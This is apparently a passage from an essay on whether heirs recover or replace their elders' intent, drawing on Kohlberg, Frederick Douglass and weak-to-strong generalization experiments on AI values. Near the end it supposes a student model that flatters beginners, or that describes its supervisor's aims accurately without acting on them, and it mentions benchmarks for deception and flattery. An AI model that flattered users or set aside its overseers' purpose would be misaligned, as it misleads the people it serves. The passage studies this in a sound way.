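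Kohlberg's ranking is the nearest thing in this research to an answer key, but it is his own judgement about which reasons are better. Carol Gilligan objected that it undervalued care for particular people. A son who moves from "I owe it to my family" to "everyone has equal rights" has advanced on Kohlberg's scale, but his mother may think he has lost something more important.

### Frederick Douglass and the founders

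An heir's departure can be hard to classify even when the historical record is unusually full. Frederick Douglass, who escaped from slavery in Maryland in 1838 and became a leading abolitionist, gave a speech about the anniversary of American independence in Rochester, New York, on 5 July 1852. He praised the signers of the Declaration of Independence and called its principles "saving principles", but he condemned the celebrations as a sham in a country that held millions of people in slavery. He also called the Constitution, properly interpreted, a "glorious liberty document".

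Many of the founders owned slaves, including Thomas Jefferson, who drafted the Declaration's statement that all men are created equal. Douglass held the country to those words, even though the founders' conduct contradicted them. The children in Bryan and Walbek's experiment followed conduct instead.

On one reading, Douglass recovered what the founders meant. Jefferson's draft of the Declaration attacked the slave trade, though Congress removed the passage. George Washington arranged in his will for the people he owned to be freed, which Douglass mentioned in the speech. Abraham Lincoln argued in 1857 that the signers knew they could not make everyone equal at once, and meant to set a standard for later generations to work towards. If Lincoln was right, slavery was a failure to live up to the founders' principles, and Douglass followed their intentions where their conduct was wrong.

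On the other reading, he revised it. In the Dred Scott case of 1857, Chief Justice Roger Taney argued that the signers could not have meant to include black people, because their conduct would then have flatly contradicted their words. The Constitution also provided for the return of people who escaped from slavery. If Taney was right about what the signers meant, Douglass gave their words a wider meaning than they intended.

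The founders may have had no single intent to recover. They disagreed about slavery, and Jefferson blamed the removal of his passage partly on South Carolina and Georgia. Douglass argued in an 1860 speech in Glasgow that the framers' intentions counted only as far as they had written them into the Constitution. Following the text led him to reject much of what the framers did.

A learner can also follow an elder's intent and still be wrong. In 1861, Alexander Stephens, vice-president of the Confederacy, said that Jefferson and most leading statesmen of his day had believed slavery was wrong in principle. Stephens broadly agreed with Lincoln about the founders' views but rejected their principle. Replacing the founders' aim could therefore make it much better, as Douglass did if Taney was right about them, or much worse, as the Confederacy did if Stephens was right. People who want AI systems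 to keep human values may want the systems both to follow what people now mean and to avoid repeating people's moral mistakes, and these goals can conflict.

Douglass was a more capable judge of slavery than the founders in one clear respect, because he had been enslaved. A student model could read his account, but it would have no such experience.

### Whose judgement the machine tests use

Weak-to-strong experiments on values use answer keys that people made. On the preference task, where Burns and colleagues had their worst results, the key was people's choices between replies. Their language tasks included ethics questions from a public collection whose makers paid online workers to write and check short scenarios. The makers left out scenarios on which the workers disagreed too much, which makes the key more reliable but removes the questions on which people's values differ most.

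Ye, Xiao and Hui (2025), in *A Pilot Study of Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Safety, Toxicity, and Legal Reasoning*, chose tasks closer to the behaviour that developers want from a chatbot. They used GPT-1 and two sizes of GPT-2, models from 2018 and 2019 that are tiny by current standards. In the safety test, the models had to recognize unsafe requests. In the toxicity test, they continued pieces of text from the web, and a lower score meant less offensive writing:

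| Test | Supervisor | Student | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety, one supervisor | 72.5% | 75.0% | 86.3% | 0.18 |
| Safety, several supervisors voting | 73.1% | 75.4% | 86.3% | 0.17 |
| Toxicity (lower is better) | 0.259 | 0.222 | 0.200 | 0.63 |

By the paper's formula, the student closed 63 per cent of the toxicity gap. The paper reports a PGR of 0.373, but that is the share left open. Voting raised the student's safety score by less than half a point and slightly lowered the PGR, though Ye and colleagues describe the improvement as significant.

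The answer keys came from very different sources. For safety, the 6,421 unsafe requests came mostly from two collections that researchers had built to test chatbots. These collections contained too few safe requests, so Ye and colleagues had ChatGPT write some. A model could therefore score well partly by recognizing ChatGPT's style. For toxicity, the key came from Perspective, an automated scoring tool trained on people's ratings of online comments. The student also beat its supervisor on the legal task, but that task asked whether an extract from a privacy policy was relevant to a question, which is hardly a test of values.

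Other recent tests also depend on somebody's judgement. Wen, Ankner and colleagues used the majority vote of four people as the answer key for chatbot replies, and Anthropic's agents used benchmarks whose makers had decided what counted as deception and flattery.

When a majority vote sets the answer key on a question of values, a student that replaces its supervisor's judgement can look as if it has recovered the right answer. Suppose 60 of 100 people call a joke harmful, so the answer key labels it harmful. The supervisor is among the other 40 and labels it harmless. If a student trained on her labels calls the joke harmful, the test counts this as recovery, because the student matched the key where its supervisor didn't. But her label was what she meant, and the student has replaced her judgement with the majority's. A developer may want this result, but it isn't evidence that the student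 understood her.

### Telling recovery from replacement

The most obvious test is to ask the elder. If the farmer thinks about his daughter's contour ploughing and agrees that it is what he wanted for the land, she has probably recovered his intent, though she may instead have persuaded him to want it. *One way or another…or both*, a study of families' attitudes to integration policies, found that adolescents influenced the attitudes of left-wing fathers over time. When such a father agrees with his daughter, he may be recognizing what he always meant or have learned a new value from her.

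An elder's agreement is weaker evidence that an heir has recovered his intent when the heir is more persuasive. Suppose the daughter is equally likely to have recovered her father's intent or replaced it, and that he would agree with her 90 per cent of the time if she had recovered it. If he would agree only 10 per cent of the time when she had replaced it, his agreement raises the chance of recovery to 90 per cent. If she could persuade him 60 per cent of the time even then, his agreement raises it only to 60 per cent. A more capable heir will often be better at arguing, so this test may get worse as the gap in capability grows.

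The farmer could write down what he wants before she makes her case, but he can't foresee every question. Pride or habit may also lead him to refuse a change that serves his purpose. And elders die, so nobody in 1852 could ask the signers of the Declaration what they thought of Douglass.

Researchers could instead ask the heir what the elder wanted. A wrong answer would suggest that the heir honestly misunderstood the elder's intent rather than replaced it. A right answer shows only that the heir knew the intent. Around a fifth of the children in Ojeda and Hatemi's surveys, for example, knew their parent's party and rejected it. Similarly, a student model that accurately describes its supervisor's aims may not act on them.

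Choices that require the heir to give something up are better evidence. If the daughter keeps ploughing along the contours when a buyer offers more for a quick harvest, she probably isn't just after money. But people also make sacrifices for causes their parents would have hated, so a sacrifice rules out that the heir has replaced her parents' values with self-interest, but she may still have sincerely adopted a new ideal. It is also unclear what would count as a sacrifice for a model.

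Another sign of recovery would be that several heirs, working separately, revise an elder's practice in the same way. They might all have seen the same purpose behind it, but they might also have gone to similar schools and absorbed the same new values from their generation. Separate AI models trained on much the same text would raise the same doubt.

Researchers could avoid some of these problems in machines by deciding the intent themselves. Suppose a weak supervisor picks what it judges to be the best of three replies to beginners' questions. The researchers record that the purpose is to help beginners learn, but don't show this to the student. The supervisor mostly picks replies that serve the purpose, but systematically errs in favour of short ones. In the test, one reply explains the method, one is short and useless, and one flatters the beginner. A student that picks the explanation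 has followed the intent, one that picks the short reply has copied the error, and one that picks the flattery has done neither. Researchers would miss that third outcome if the test offered only the first two replies.

The student that picks the flattery may have replaced the purpose with one of its own, or it may have misjudged what helps beginners. The researchers could ask it separately which reply teaches the most to tell these two cases apart. The experiment would also work only for purposes that people can write down in advance. Many people are unsure how much they owe to distant strangers or to animals, so researchers would have no settled intent to compare with a student's answer on those questions.
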